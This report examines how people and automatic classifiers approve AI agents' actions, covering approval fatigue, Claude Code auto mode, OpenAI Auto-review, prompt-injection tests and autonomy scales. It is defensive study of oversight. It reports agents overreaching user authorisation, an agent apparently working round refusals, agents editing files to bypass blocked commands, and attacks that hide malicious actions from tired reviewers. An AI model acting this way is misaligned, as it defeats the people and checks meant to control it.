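| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreach requests that people approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, the group with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved every action (95% confidence interval, 8.1 to 32.1 points). The time it saved was too small to distinguish from chance.

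The rules did so badly because most of them left the decision for later. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Under an "ask" rule, the assistant still needed a person's approval for each action. It made 199 requests to overreach, and participants approved 133 of them. Only 15 overreach actions ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

It is less clear why people who had written rules approved so much more. The strictest participants may have chosen "never", leaving more lenient ones to answer the requests, but this could explain only part of the difference. For spending, 31 of the 35 participants chose "ask", and 19 of those 31 approved the lounge pass. Even if the other four would all have refused it, the approval rate would be 54%, compared with 32% in the group that was asked about every action. Writing rules may also have made people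 feel protected and so less careful (risk compensation), but Yan didn't ask for their reasons.

People also approved actions they had earlier ruled out. Before the simulated day, everyone judged some example actions. The group with rules later received 56 requests to approve overreach that they had said the assistant should never commit, and they approved 24. Participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control, so a company shouldn't treat that feeling as evidence that it is protected.

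Approving overreach wasn't always a mistake. One of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm the flight. Many travellers would welcome that call, and 88% of the people who reviewed every action approved it. If we leave it out, the people who reviewed every action approved 32% of overreach requests and the group with rules approved 61%, so the gap remains.

The study has other weaknesses. Yan assigned people to the groups at random at first, but later added participants only to the group that wrote rules. Among the 94 people recruited before this change, the difference was 25.0 points, although only 16 wrote rules. Nobody risked real money or data. The difference between writing rules and letting a model decide what to ask was no longer statistically reliable after a correction for multiple comparisons.

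People who approved every action here blocked about 60% of overreach, far better than Anthropic's testers did. They made only 18 decisions, and 7 of the requests were overreach, so they were often reminded to pay attention. An employee who sees one bad request in a thousand would be reminded far less often.

Yan's result is weak evidence against guardrails, because participants mostly chose not to set any. A "never" rule for private information would have blocked every overreach action in that category without blocking any necessary ones, yet only 10 of 35 people chose it. The categories were also too broad, so a ban on spending would have stopped the lounge pass but also the airport ride the user had asked for. A company can write narrower limits, and it has more reason than an individual to do so because it will use them thousands of times.

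### A model of a tired reviewer

If people become less careful as requests pile up, asking more often could let more danger through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this trade-off for a coding agent. An automatic guard gives each proposed action a risk score and escalates those above a threshold to a person. The person's reliability, meaning the chance of catching a dangerous action, depends on how many they have already reviewed:

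r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of reviews so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches everything for the first 25 reviews. Reliability then falls by two percentage points with each further review until it reaches 20% after 65 reviews, where it stays.

A dangerous action can get through if the guard allows it without asking, or if the guard escalates it to a person who is too tired to notice the danger. Lowering the threshold for escalation reduces the guard's misses, but it also gives the reviewer more actions to check, so the reviewer misses more. Turan tried different thresholds on 125 actions and found the escalation rate that let the least danger through.

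| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to escalate | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At a capacity of 25, escalating everything gives the reviewer 125 actions, and they catch only a fifth of the danger in the last 60. Escalating 64% gives them 80 actions, and only the last 15 are reviewed that poorly. The improvement in review outweighs the added risk from dangerous actions that the guard now allows by itself.

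This is a simulation in which no person reviewed any actions, and the shape of the result follows from the fatigue curve that Turan assumed. The percentages are specific to a deliberately difficult set of actions, two-thirds of which Turan had labelled as needing approval or a block, so a company whose agent rarely does anything dangerous can't use the table to decide how much to escalate.

Anthropic's experiment suggests that people are inattentive from the start. Its testers began at about 17% and fell to about 5%, whereas Turan's reviewer starts out perfect and falls to 20%. If people start that low, asking them less often can help, but it can't bring them close to Turan's starting point.

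The simulation is more useful for showing how companies can misjudge an approval step. When Turan scored the guard as if the reviewer never made mistakes, with a heavy penalty for missed danger, the best policy was to escalate almost every action. Many companies also assume a perfect reviewer when they add an approval step and count every escalated action as safe.

An attacker can exploit a tired reviewer by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, when the guard escalated 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, the attack succeeded 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. When the guard escalated 26%, the attack always failed until there were about 100 harmless actions. With 250, the attack succeeded about 80% of the time under either policy.

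Reviewers may also disagree about what counts as dangerous. Turan had a language model play three reviewers and label the 125 actions. The pragmatic reviewer considered 87 of them safe and the cautious one only 45. Real people might agree more or less, but a company with several reviewers should expect approval to depend partly on who is on duty.

### What practitioners say they do

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents, then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default (people could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of using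 an agent. Another said that with three hours to deliver something, they wouldn't read anything.

About 77% of respondents also said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% said they did so when a request was unexpected. But Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, so people may be less selective than they believe. The survey's respondents were volunteers from professional networks and social media, and they reported their own behavior.

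One developer interviewed turned down several requests from OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on. The developer couldn't tell whether it had found an acceptable alternative or a way round the refusal. Someone who refuses to let an agent open a password file may object only to opening that file, or to any approach that needs the password. Salerno and colleagues want permission systems to let people specify which they mean.

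### How agents wear down their reviewers

Mitchell and colleagues argue that these weaknesses will get worse as agents improve. They build on a 1983 paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, who noticed that operators of automated plants get less practice as the machines do more, yet are expected to take over when a machine fails in an unusual way. Similarly, a purchasing manager who no longer compares quotes may gradually lose the ability to tell a bad one from a good one.

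*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for the point at which agents produce more than people can review. Reviewers then trust the output too readily, approve by reflex and may eventually lose the skills they need to judge it. This can begin long before any visible failure, so a company with a clean record may already have an approval step that doesn't work.

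Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers may train an agent on people's approvals, treating them as a sign that it did well. If tired people approve requests that sound confident and are easy to skim, the agent could learn to write requests that way, which would make them even harder to review critically.

Their position paper draws much of its evidence from aviation, medicine and studies of chatbots. They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, and reply that a search engine only returns results to evaluate, while an agent asks for permission to act. That difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. Nobody has followed the same reviewers for a year to find out whether they get worse at catching an agent's errors.

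### Fewer requests

Asking managers for approval less often should reduce approval fatigue. Hard limits can settle the clear cases, so managers see only the orders in between. Turan's simulation supports this approach. The decline Anthropic measured suggests that preventing fatigue could triple the share of dangers people catch, though they would still miss most of them.

In Yan's experiment, however, people who received 10 requests chosen by a model approved slightly more overreach than people who received 18. A session of about 11 minutes is probably too short to make anyone tired, so this doesn't refute the idea that sending fewer requests helps by reducing fatigue. But fewer requests do not automatically lead to better decisions.

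Yan suggests that a system could learn narrower rules from repeated decisions. If someone always approves emails to one supplier, the system could offer to send those automatically and keep asking about emails to new suppliers. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline rather than a real preference. The system should therefore ask the person to confirm the rule, preferably when they aren't busy.

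For reversible actions, Yan also proposes a short countdown in which the user can cancel, instead of having the agent wait for approval. This would suit a calendar change but not a bank transfer, since a user who looks away for a moment has in effect approved the action. Yan did not test either idea.

Reviewing plans is another way to reduce the number of decisions, and the 39% rejection rate suggests that people take it more seriously. But it can't replace later checks, because an agent may depart from an approved plan when it encounters a problem or reads a planted instruction that wasn't there when the user approved. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. They propose also letting the agent finish a logical unit of work, then having a person review the whole batch before any of it takes effect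 outside the system. Reviewing a batch would also reveal a purchase that the agent had split into two orders.

Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This advice is more defensible than the experiment might suggest, because a developer who makes one such change a week, and knows it could take down the company's website, is in a very different position from a tester on the fiftieth prompt of the session. But Anthropic gives no detection rate for such reviews.

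### Prompts that state the consequences

People may also decide better when the request explains what will happen. Hossain and colleagues tested this with 80 volunteers, who each approved or denied 12 actions using one of four designs. The first was a conventional prompt that briefly described the next action. The second added the action's exact details, such as the file and recipient. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a full log of the agent's actions. The fourth combined the same facts into a statement such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows", with links to the evidence.

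| Prompt | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| With exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| With instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| With consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of moving from the log to the consequence statement is less certain. After adjustment, the statement reduced unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval ranged from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The researchers did not register their analysis in advance and describe it as exploratory. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions with either design.

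Half of the proposed actions in the experiment were malicious, which is far more than most companies would see. Suppose only 5 of 1,000 requests were unsafe and reviewers behaved as they did in the experiment. With the conventional prompt, they would stop about 2 of the 5 and refuse about 83 harmless requests. With the prompt that stated the consequence, they would stop about 4 but refuse about 141 harmless requests. At the median speeds, the work would also take about nine hours instead of four and a half. Reviewers who rarely saw an unsafe request would probably become less suspicious and refuse fewer requests of both kinds.

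The accuracy of a consequence statement depends on the software that writes it. Hossain and colleagues' program records which data went into each file, and it identified 89.2% of violations in a separate test. A reviewer might approve a violation it missed more confidently because the statement looked harmless. The program could also block actions without asking anyone, which cut the rate of unsafe effects from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent. If software can identify a violation clearly enough to block it, the company may not need a person to review the action.

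Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts also state whether anyone can undo the action and how. A person asked to approve a deletion would then know whether a backup exists. Their interviews suggest that people care about this, but the researchers didn't test whether including it improves decisions.

### Rotation, friction and planted errors

Other remedies are meant to keep the reviewer alert. Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, rotation between tasks and sharing long jobs among several people. These are common-sense responses to fatigue, but nobody has tested them on people who approve agents' actions. If fatigue caused the decline in Anthropic's study, changing reviewers before the fiftieth prompt might avoid much of it. Breaks don't preserve the reviewer's skill, but regular practice without the agent could help.

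They also propose deliberate friction. At the refund shop, a supervisor could write down the refund they think is fair before seeing the agent's figure, so that it doesn't influence them. This would take longer than clicking a button, and research on other AI systems suggests that people may dislike designs that make them think harder. The shop could do this for 30 large refunds a day, but not for 1,000.

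Planting known errors measures attention more than it improves it. The shop could slip one false $20,000 refund a day into the 30 that supervisors review, with software to prevent payment if they approve it. At $3 a review, this would cost $60 over 20 days. The shop could have some confidence in the gate if supervisors caught 18 of the 20 false refunds, but if they caught only 3, it would know that the approvals in its log meant very little. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers may be tempted to judge performance by it. Staff might then learn to recognise the planted errors without getting better at finding real ones.

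Companies can also change who approves actions and how those people are rewarded. A reviewer whose bonus depends on the number of orders processed will be reluctant to stop one, however clear the prompt. In the laptop example, the sales manager may know best whether the team needs six laptops, but someone outside the sales team should approve the €6,900 purchase.

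## Can an automatic reviewer take the person's place?

A model that reviews an agent's actions doesn't get tired or face pressure from a sales manager to hurry. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode stopped 89% of the planted commands, but those commands were plainly dangerous. In two other tests, it missed 17% and 81% of the overreach.

### How auto mode decides

Claude Code sorts an agent's actions into three tiers, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, run without review, as do any actions the user's rules allow. Auto mode suspends any rule broad enough to permit almost any command, such as one that allows every Python script. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without review, because developers can inspect and reverse them with version control, software that keeps earlier copies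 of each file. All other actions, including system commands, web requests and changes outside the project, go to the reviewer, a model that Anthropic calls a classifier.

The classifier works in two stages. In the first, it answers only yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. An action that passes runs immediately. If the first stage flags the action, the model reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower reasoning is rarely needed.

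The default policy has more than 20 rules about actions to block, such as destroying data, switching off security logs or searching for passwords the user never mentioned. The classifier also has to decide whether the user authorised the action. Anything the agent chose by itself counts as unauthorised unless the user's words cover it.

Auto mode's classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Auto mode withholds the agent's explanations because an agent might write that the user had already agreed to a deletion, and the classifier might believe it. It also withholds the results that tools return, since these could contain planted instructions. Without those results, the classifier can't tell whether an agent that cancels job 123 looked that number up or invented it. When Anthropic included the explanations and results, the classifier did worse at spotting overreach.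 When Anthropic gave it only the tool calls, the classifier missed the least danger but blocked actions the user had plainly requested.

The refund shop couldn't copy this design unchanged. A developer using Claude Code has the authority to approve what the agent does, but a customer asking for a refund does not. The shop's reviewer would need to base its approvals on the company's rules and order records, and treat the customer's message as a claim to check.

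When auto mode blocks an action, it tells the agent why, and the agent can look for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code returns to asking the user. If nobody is there to ask, it ends the session.

### Ten dangerous actions in 10,000

In March 2026, Anthropic reported how auto mode performed on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees and 52 real cases of overreach. Auto mode's two stages together stopped 0.4% of the ordinary calls and missed 17% of the overreach cases. The first stage alone stopped 8.5% of the ordinary calls and missed 6.6% of the overreach cases.

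Seventeen per cent of 52 actions is only about nine, so the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 9% to 30%. The sample may also make auto mode look better than it is, because it includes only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged later. Subtler overreach may have gone unnoticed and so been left out of the sample.

The practical effect of these rates depends on how often the agent does something dangerous. Suppose it takes 10,000 actions, 10 of which are dangerous.

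| | Dangerous actions caught | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions stopped | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 9.3 | 0.7 | 849 | 1% |
| Both stages | 8.3 | 1.7 | 40 | 17% |

Even with both stages, five out of six blocks are mistakes. If 100 of the 10,000 actions were dangerous, about one-third of the same classifier's blocks would be mistakes.

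The second stage prevents about 800 false blocks and lets through one more dangerous action. Whether that is a good trade depends on what a false block costs. If the agent tries another way at a cost of 10 cents, using the first stage alone would cost about $80 for each extra dangerous action caught, which would be cheap if the action could delete a customer database. If staff checked every block at the shop's $3 per review, the cost would be about $2,400. The company could reasonably use the first stage alone for a few kinds of catastrophic action and both stages for everything else.

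The stricter setting would also interrupt long sessions. At a false-block rate of 8.5%, false blocks alone would reach the limit of 20 after about 235 harmless actions, compared with 5,000 at 0.4%. OpenAI made a similar choice for a code-review tool, accepting somewhat more missed problems in return for fewer false alarms.

When dangerous actions are rare, it is also hard to judge a reviewer by how often it blocks something. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, a set of customer stories for Anthropic, reports that about 10% of recent sessions at the software company Gusto included a block, and treats this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But with a false-positive rate of 0.4%, about 10% of sessions would include a block even if each consisted of about 26 actions, all harmless. Gusto would have to check how many of the blocks were correct.

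In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) may not have agreed to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

### Vague requests

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested this weakness with a benchmark called AmPermBench. They wrote 128 requests for routine maintenance, such as cancelling old computing jobs, deleting stale files and restarting faulty services. The user's aim was clear, but the request often left its exact scope open. A fixed rule used details such as the owner and ticket number to determine which items the user had authorised the agent to touch.

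The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them went beyond what the user had authorised. Auto mode let through 115 of the 142, or 81.0% (95% confidence interval, 73.8% to 87.4%). It also stopped 22 of the 111 authorised actions, or 19.8%.

| | Unauthorised actions let through | Authorised actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 actions | 81.0% | 19.8% |
| 160 actions the classifier reviewed | 70.3% | 31.9% |
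| 93 file edits it didn't review | 100% | 0% |

Part of the problem was that auto mode exempted edits inside the project from review. The test environment kept its lists of jobs and of stored files in the project folder. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for cancelling a job or deleting a file, it sometimes edited the list directly. Auto mode might therefore block the command but allow an edit with the same effect. A business that keeps prices or access rights in project files would have the same gap. Version control would help only if someone checked the edits before they took effect.

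Deleting stored files accounted for 78 of the 115 misses, so the overall figure depends heavily on that task. Without it, auto mode missed 37 of 58 unauthorised actions, or about 64%, which is still far above 17%.

Ji and colleagues say the two rates aren't comparable, and the choice of tasks explains most of the gap. Anthropic collected cases of accidental overreach from ordinary work, whereas the benchmark put authorised and unauthorised items with similar names side by side. Auto mode was worst at spotting a precise action on a single wrong item. It missed 94.4% of unauthorised actions when the request named one target and 77.6% when the request covered a broad group, though the mix of tasks accounts for some of that difference.

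However, these vague requests are similar to the ones Anthropic says auto mode should handle. Anthropic's examples of actions to block include deleting shared branches (separate lines of work on the same code) after a request to "clean up old branches", and guessing which job a user wants to cancel. On the benchmark, auto mode missed 17 of 22 unauthorised actions in branch cleanup and 17 of 32 in job cancellation.

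A change of version explains little of the gap, because the researchers tested auto mode in April, soon after Anthropic reported its figures. But Anthropic has since changed the classifier, so a test today might give a different result. The study also tested one agent model on simulated systems, and another model judged the actions. A person checked 50 of those judgments and agreed with 44.

With auto mode, the agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely, compared with 29.7% when it ran without approvals. The improvement came from the task of restarting services, where auto mode blocked some unauthorised restarts.

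Suppose the refund shop has an automatic reviewer check the 30 refunds a day above its $500 cap, at almost no running cost. If the reviewer misses 17% of the large errors, the shop makes about $1,460 a day. If it misses 81%, the shop makes about $180, before paying staff to sort out about six false blocks. Neither rate was measured on refunds, so the shop would have to test the reviewer on its own cases, including some vague ones.

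### Commands with hidden effects

A reviewer can also approve something dangerous because the danger isn't visible in the command. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an instruction to clear out old files and rebuild a program. It deletes only temporary files in one project but the source code in another, depending on a script it runs.

The researchers created 102 tasks with harm hidden in this way and a harmless twin of each, with the same request and command. The agent caused harm in 71.6% of the dangerous tasks with no approval and 62.7% under auto mode. Auto mode blocked 3.9% of the harmless twins. On another 682 tasks, where the harm was usually easier to see, the agent caused harm in 19.7% with no approval and 14.8% under auto mode. The researchers ran the classifier on an OpenAI model, so the results reflect auto mode's design more than Anthropic's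 product. They were also promoting their own system, Caper.

Caper runs each command in an isolated environment and gives the reviewer a short report of what happened, such as which files the command changed. If the reviewer approves, the changes stay. Otherwise, Caper restores the previous state. To find out how much the report helped, Wu and colleagues gave the same reviewer different information about the tasks with hidden harm.

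| Information given to the reviewer | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus a model's prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus the effects observed | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without the report of actual effects, the reviewer prevented a lot of harm, but only by blocking most of the harmless tasks too. Predicting the effects reduced the harm further, but the reviewer still blocked just as many harmless tasks. With the report, it could distinguish harmful tasks from harmless ones.

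A company can use this approach only when the effects stay inside the isolated environment. It could test a database change on a copy and count the missing records, but it can't test an email by sending it to a customer. The researchers switched off network access for this reason. They didn't test the system against an attacker who knew how it worked.

### Changes since March

Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested it with synthetic attacks and shared the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. Anthropic reports that the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across all of Apollo's attacks, including a set Anthropic never saw. On the unseen set, the classifier caught about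 half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Anthropic cautions that the 7% miss rate doesn't apply to ordinary work.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged. A model graded the harm in each session and judged whether the user had explicitly asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for, at the level of deleting records from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

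This is some evidence that auto mode does better in real work, but users chose which mode to run, possibly based on the task. The figures also cover only flagged sessions. If the software flagged auto mode sessions three times as often as manual ones, auto mode would have the higher rate of serious harm overall. Anthropic doesn't say how often the software flagged each kind.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test how well auto mode protects against planted instructions. The company ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. Only 0.09% of attacks succeeded when the same models ran without approvals, so auto mode could add very little protection. With only 72 scenarios, even a perfect score is consistent with failure on about 4% of similar ones.

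*Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* describes an August result in which a researcher named Rehberger got attacks past Claude Opus 5 in auto mode. One method succeeded in three of five runs, and two versions of another succeeded in three of five and four of five. Five runs are too few to estimate a general rate, but they show that the perfect score did not extend to every attack.

Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on those plans the next week. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code version 2.1.283 and later starts in auto mode on every plan when used in a terminal or the code editor VS Code. In its October announcement, though, Anthropic promised to email administrators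 at large companies before changing the default for them.

Some users still review certain work by hand. Vorwerck reports that an engineer at Gusto leaves auto mode when he works on live infrastructure, and that an engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, leaves it when Claude comments on a colleague's code. Both use auto mode for most other work.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI released a similar reviewer for its coding agent, Codex, in April 2026. Codex works in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can change certain files and has no network access by default. It can act freely inside the sandbox but must request approval before doing anything outside it. A second agent now answers those requests in place of the user (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*).

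In an illustration with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use, Codex took 9,280 inside the sandbox and asked to take the other 720 outside it. The reviewer approved 713 and refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after 4 of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other 3. With manual approval, the user would have received all 720 requests. The sandbox, a hard limit, therefore removed far more approval work than the reviewer did, although the proportions depend on how a company sets up its sandbox.

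The two products give their reviewers different evidence. OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, describes a reviewer that can read the agent's messages to the user and its tool results, but not its private reasoning. This access could help the reviewer confirm that the agent looked up a job number, but it also exposes the reviewer to text an attacker may have planted.

| | Auto mode | Auto-review |
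|---|---|---|
| Actions reviewed | Those not exempt as reads, project edits or permitted by rules | Those that need approval to go beyond the sandbox or other limits |
| Evidence | User's messages and agent's tool calls | These, plus agent's messages and tool results |
| Limit on repeated blocks | 3 in a row or 20 in a session | 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |
| Ordinary actions blocked | 0.4% of all tool calls | 0.9% of requests reviewed |
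| Overreach missed | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of synthetic cases |

The last two rows don't show which product is better. OpenAI counts only the actions that reach its reviewer, and its refusals came to 0.07% of all actions. OpenAI also used invented cases of overreach, which may be easier to recognise than the real ones in Anthropic's sample.

Trajectory Labs tested both products on the same planted instructions. Attacks succeeded 5.83% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review, and 19.03% of the time when the model had full access and no reviewer. Auto-review seems to have prevented more than two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. However, Anthropic paid for the test, and OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

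Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that testers misled the reviewer into approving commands. They also warn that the reviewer isn't designed to catch a model that deliberately hides its intentions, which could make a request look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox.

### Reading a permission

In a business, permission for an action can change. For example, a supervisor can let the agent issue a particular refund and then withdraw that permission. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, tested whether reviewers notice such changes. Each of their 50 scenarios had four versions with the same action but different evidence of permission, so that the action was allowed in two versions and forbidden in the other two. They tested eight reviewers, but not auto mode or Auto-review.

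Two reviewers made no mistakes on the 160 versions used for the final test. One was Qwen3.5-27B, a general model, and the other was OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which checks actions against a written policy. Another reviewer, built to detect harmful content, allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden actions. An unauthorised refund contains nothing offensive or violent, so a content filter has nothing in it to detect.

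The perfect scores suggest that a model can follow a permission when it is given the policy and the evidence. The classifier in auto mode has to infer permission from a conversation, which may be why it performs worse. A company could help its reviewer by recording who has approved what, and for how long.

Some reviewers prevented harm without making a decision. When the researchers asked the smaller model Qwen3.5-9B for a detailed written review, 117 to 124 of its 160 answers were in a format the software couldn't use, so the software blocked those actions. At most two forbidden actions went ahead, but the reviewer completed only 10 to 13 of the 80 lawful ones. Counting only the forbidden actions would have made it look excellent. Forcing the answers into a fixed format solved the problem, and the model then completed 68 or 69 lawful actions.

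### When reviewer and agent make the same mistakes

An agent may take a dangerous action because its model wrongly judges it harmless. A reviewer that runs on the same model may repeat the error, as Project Vend's CEO agent seems to have done with its subordinate. Withholding the agent's explanations prevents them from persuading the reviewer, but the reviewer can still reach the same wrong conclusion on its own.

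Suppose a reviewer wrongly approves 170 out of 1,000 dangerous actions, a miss rate of 17%. If an agent with unrelated weaknesses proposes 100 of the 1,000, the reviewer will wrongly approve about 17. But an agent that runs on the same model as the reviewer may mostly propose actions that the model misclassifies as harmless. In the worst case, all 100 are among the 170, and the reviewer approves every one.

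Tests that plant dangerous commands can't detect this problem, because the agent didn't choose the commands. Anthropic's 52 cases of overreach are more informative, since Claude attempted them in real work. In AmPermBench, the agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same model Anthropic says it used for the classifier. Sharing a model may have contributed to the high miss rate, but Ji and colleagues would have to repeat the test with a different agent to find out.

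Using models from different companies for the agent and the reviewer might help, but not if both lack the same information. In Wu and colleagues' test of auto mode, the agent used a model from Z.ai and the classifier used one from OpenAI, and the agent still caused harm in 62.7% of the tasks with hidden effects. The report of observed effects helped far more, because it gave the reviewer facts that were missing from the command.

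A second reviewer can also stop a lot of legitimate work. Jing and colleagues combined reviewers on 1,215 formal permission requests, allowing an action only if every reviewer agreed. Qwen3.5-27B alone wrongly approved one of the 448 forbidden requests and correctly approved 757 of the 767 lawful ones. Adding the smaller Qwen model, from the same family, didn't catch the mistake and blocked another 109 lawful requests. Adding gpt-oss-safeguard instead caught the mistake but blocked another 171. One mistake is too few to show that models in the same family tend to miss the same things. One reviewer would be the better choice here unless a wrong approval does at least 171 times as much harm as blocking a lawful request.

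A hard limit applies even when a model misjudges an action. Nuro's engineers use Claude Code's settings to deny the most dangerous commands outright, and these rules apply before the classifier reviews anything. Anthropic also offers "hard denies", which are kinds of action that the classifier should never approve, such as sending secrets outside the company. But the classifier still has to recognise such an action, so a hard deny is weaker than a network rule that blocks the transfer.

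## How much freedom should an agent get, and who decides?

Rules, people and automatic reviewers all let some dangerous actions through. A company therefore has to decide which actions an agent may take alone, which need approval and which it may never take. One level of freedom won't work for the whole company, because even a single agent's actions can have very different consequences. The refund shop's agent might look up an order and then return $20,000 to a hotel.

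IMDA lists factors that make a mistake more harmful, such as access to sensitive data, the power to change records and actions that are hard to reverse. Other factors make a mistake more likely, including a complex task, contact with untrusted systems and the freedom to choose every step. *Governing Agentic AI in Enterprise Workflows* (Mutale, Kumar and Sivasubramaniam, 2026) also treats autonomy as something a company can adjust to the risk of each workflow. On that basis, the shop might use the following settings.

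| Action | Possible loss | Can anyone undo it? | Who bears the loss | Reasonable setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | Privacy, if it is someone else's order | No | Customer | Act alone, but only on this customer's orders |
| Refund $40 | $40 | Rarely | Shop | Act alone, within a daily total |
| Refund $20,000 | $20,000 | Rarely | Shop | Ask first, or leave it to staff |
| Email an order history | Hard to price | No | Customer | Act alone, but only to the address on the account |
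| Change where payouts go | All the shop's takings | Rarely | Shop | Never |

How much freedom an agent gets should also depend on its record on each task. A good record on small refunds might justify a higher refund cap, but it wouldn't justify letting the agent change the payout account.

### Scales of autonomy

Engineers have long ranked machines by how much they do without people. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea machines, and adopts a newer scale designed for AI agents, from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025). In that paper, Feng, McDonald and Zhang define each level by the user's role. They treat autonomy as a design decision that doesn't have to follow from capability. A developer can make a capable agent consult its user before every action, or let a weaker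 one work alone on a narrow task.

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a scale for use at the oil company ExxonMobil, where all six authors work. The scale has separate ratings, each from 1 to 5, for what an agent can do and what it is allowed to do. Capability sets the highest level of permission the company will consider. Reviewers then decide whether the risk at that level is acceptable. If it isn't, they move down one level at a time until it is. If the risk is unacceptable even at level 1, the company shouldn't deploy the agent without redesigning it.

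| Level | Feng and colleagues: the user's role | Zheng and colleagues: what the company permits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator, who directs the work and calls on the agent for help | A person does the task and calls the agent for single steps |
| 2 | Collaborator, who plans and works alongside the agent | The agent advises, and people carry out every action |
| 3 | Consultant, who gives feedback while the agent leads | The agent acts under supervision, and each action needs approval, a way to undo it or another way to limit the harm |
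| 4 | Approver, who decides only in specified risky cases | People set goals and limits but don't approve individual steps |
| 5 | Observer, who only monitors | The agent makes decisions within policies that people authorised beforehand |

The same level number means different things on the two scales. At level 2, an agent on Feng and colleagues' scale carries out its own share of the work, while one on ExxonMobil's scale may only give advice. If the shop's agent issues refunds up to $100 on its own and asks about larger ones, it is at level 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale and somewhere between 3 and 4 on ExxonMobil's. A buyer who hears that a product is "level 4" needs to know which scale the seller means, and for which actions.

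Zheng and colleagues apply their scale to two working systems. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It is capable of level 4, but the company holds it at level 3 because a careless repair could corrupt other systems that use the data. The other helps engineers review about 20,000 field reports a year. It is capable of level 3 but may only advise, because its conclusions are hard to check against an outside source and a wrong choice of equipment can't be undone after installation in a well. The cases show how the company reasons, but the paper gives no error or incident rates for either system. It therefore can't show that the chosen levels were right, although Zheng and colleagues say the cases demonstrate that the framework manages risk effectively.

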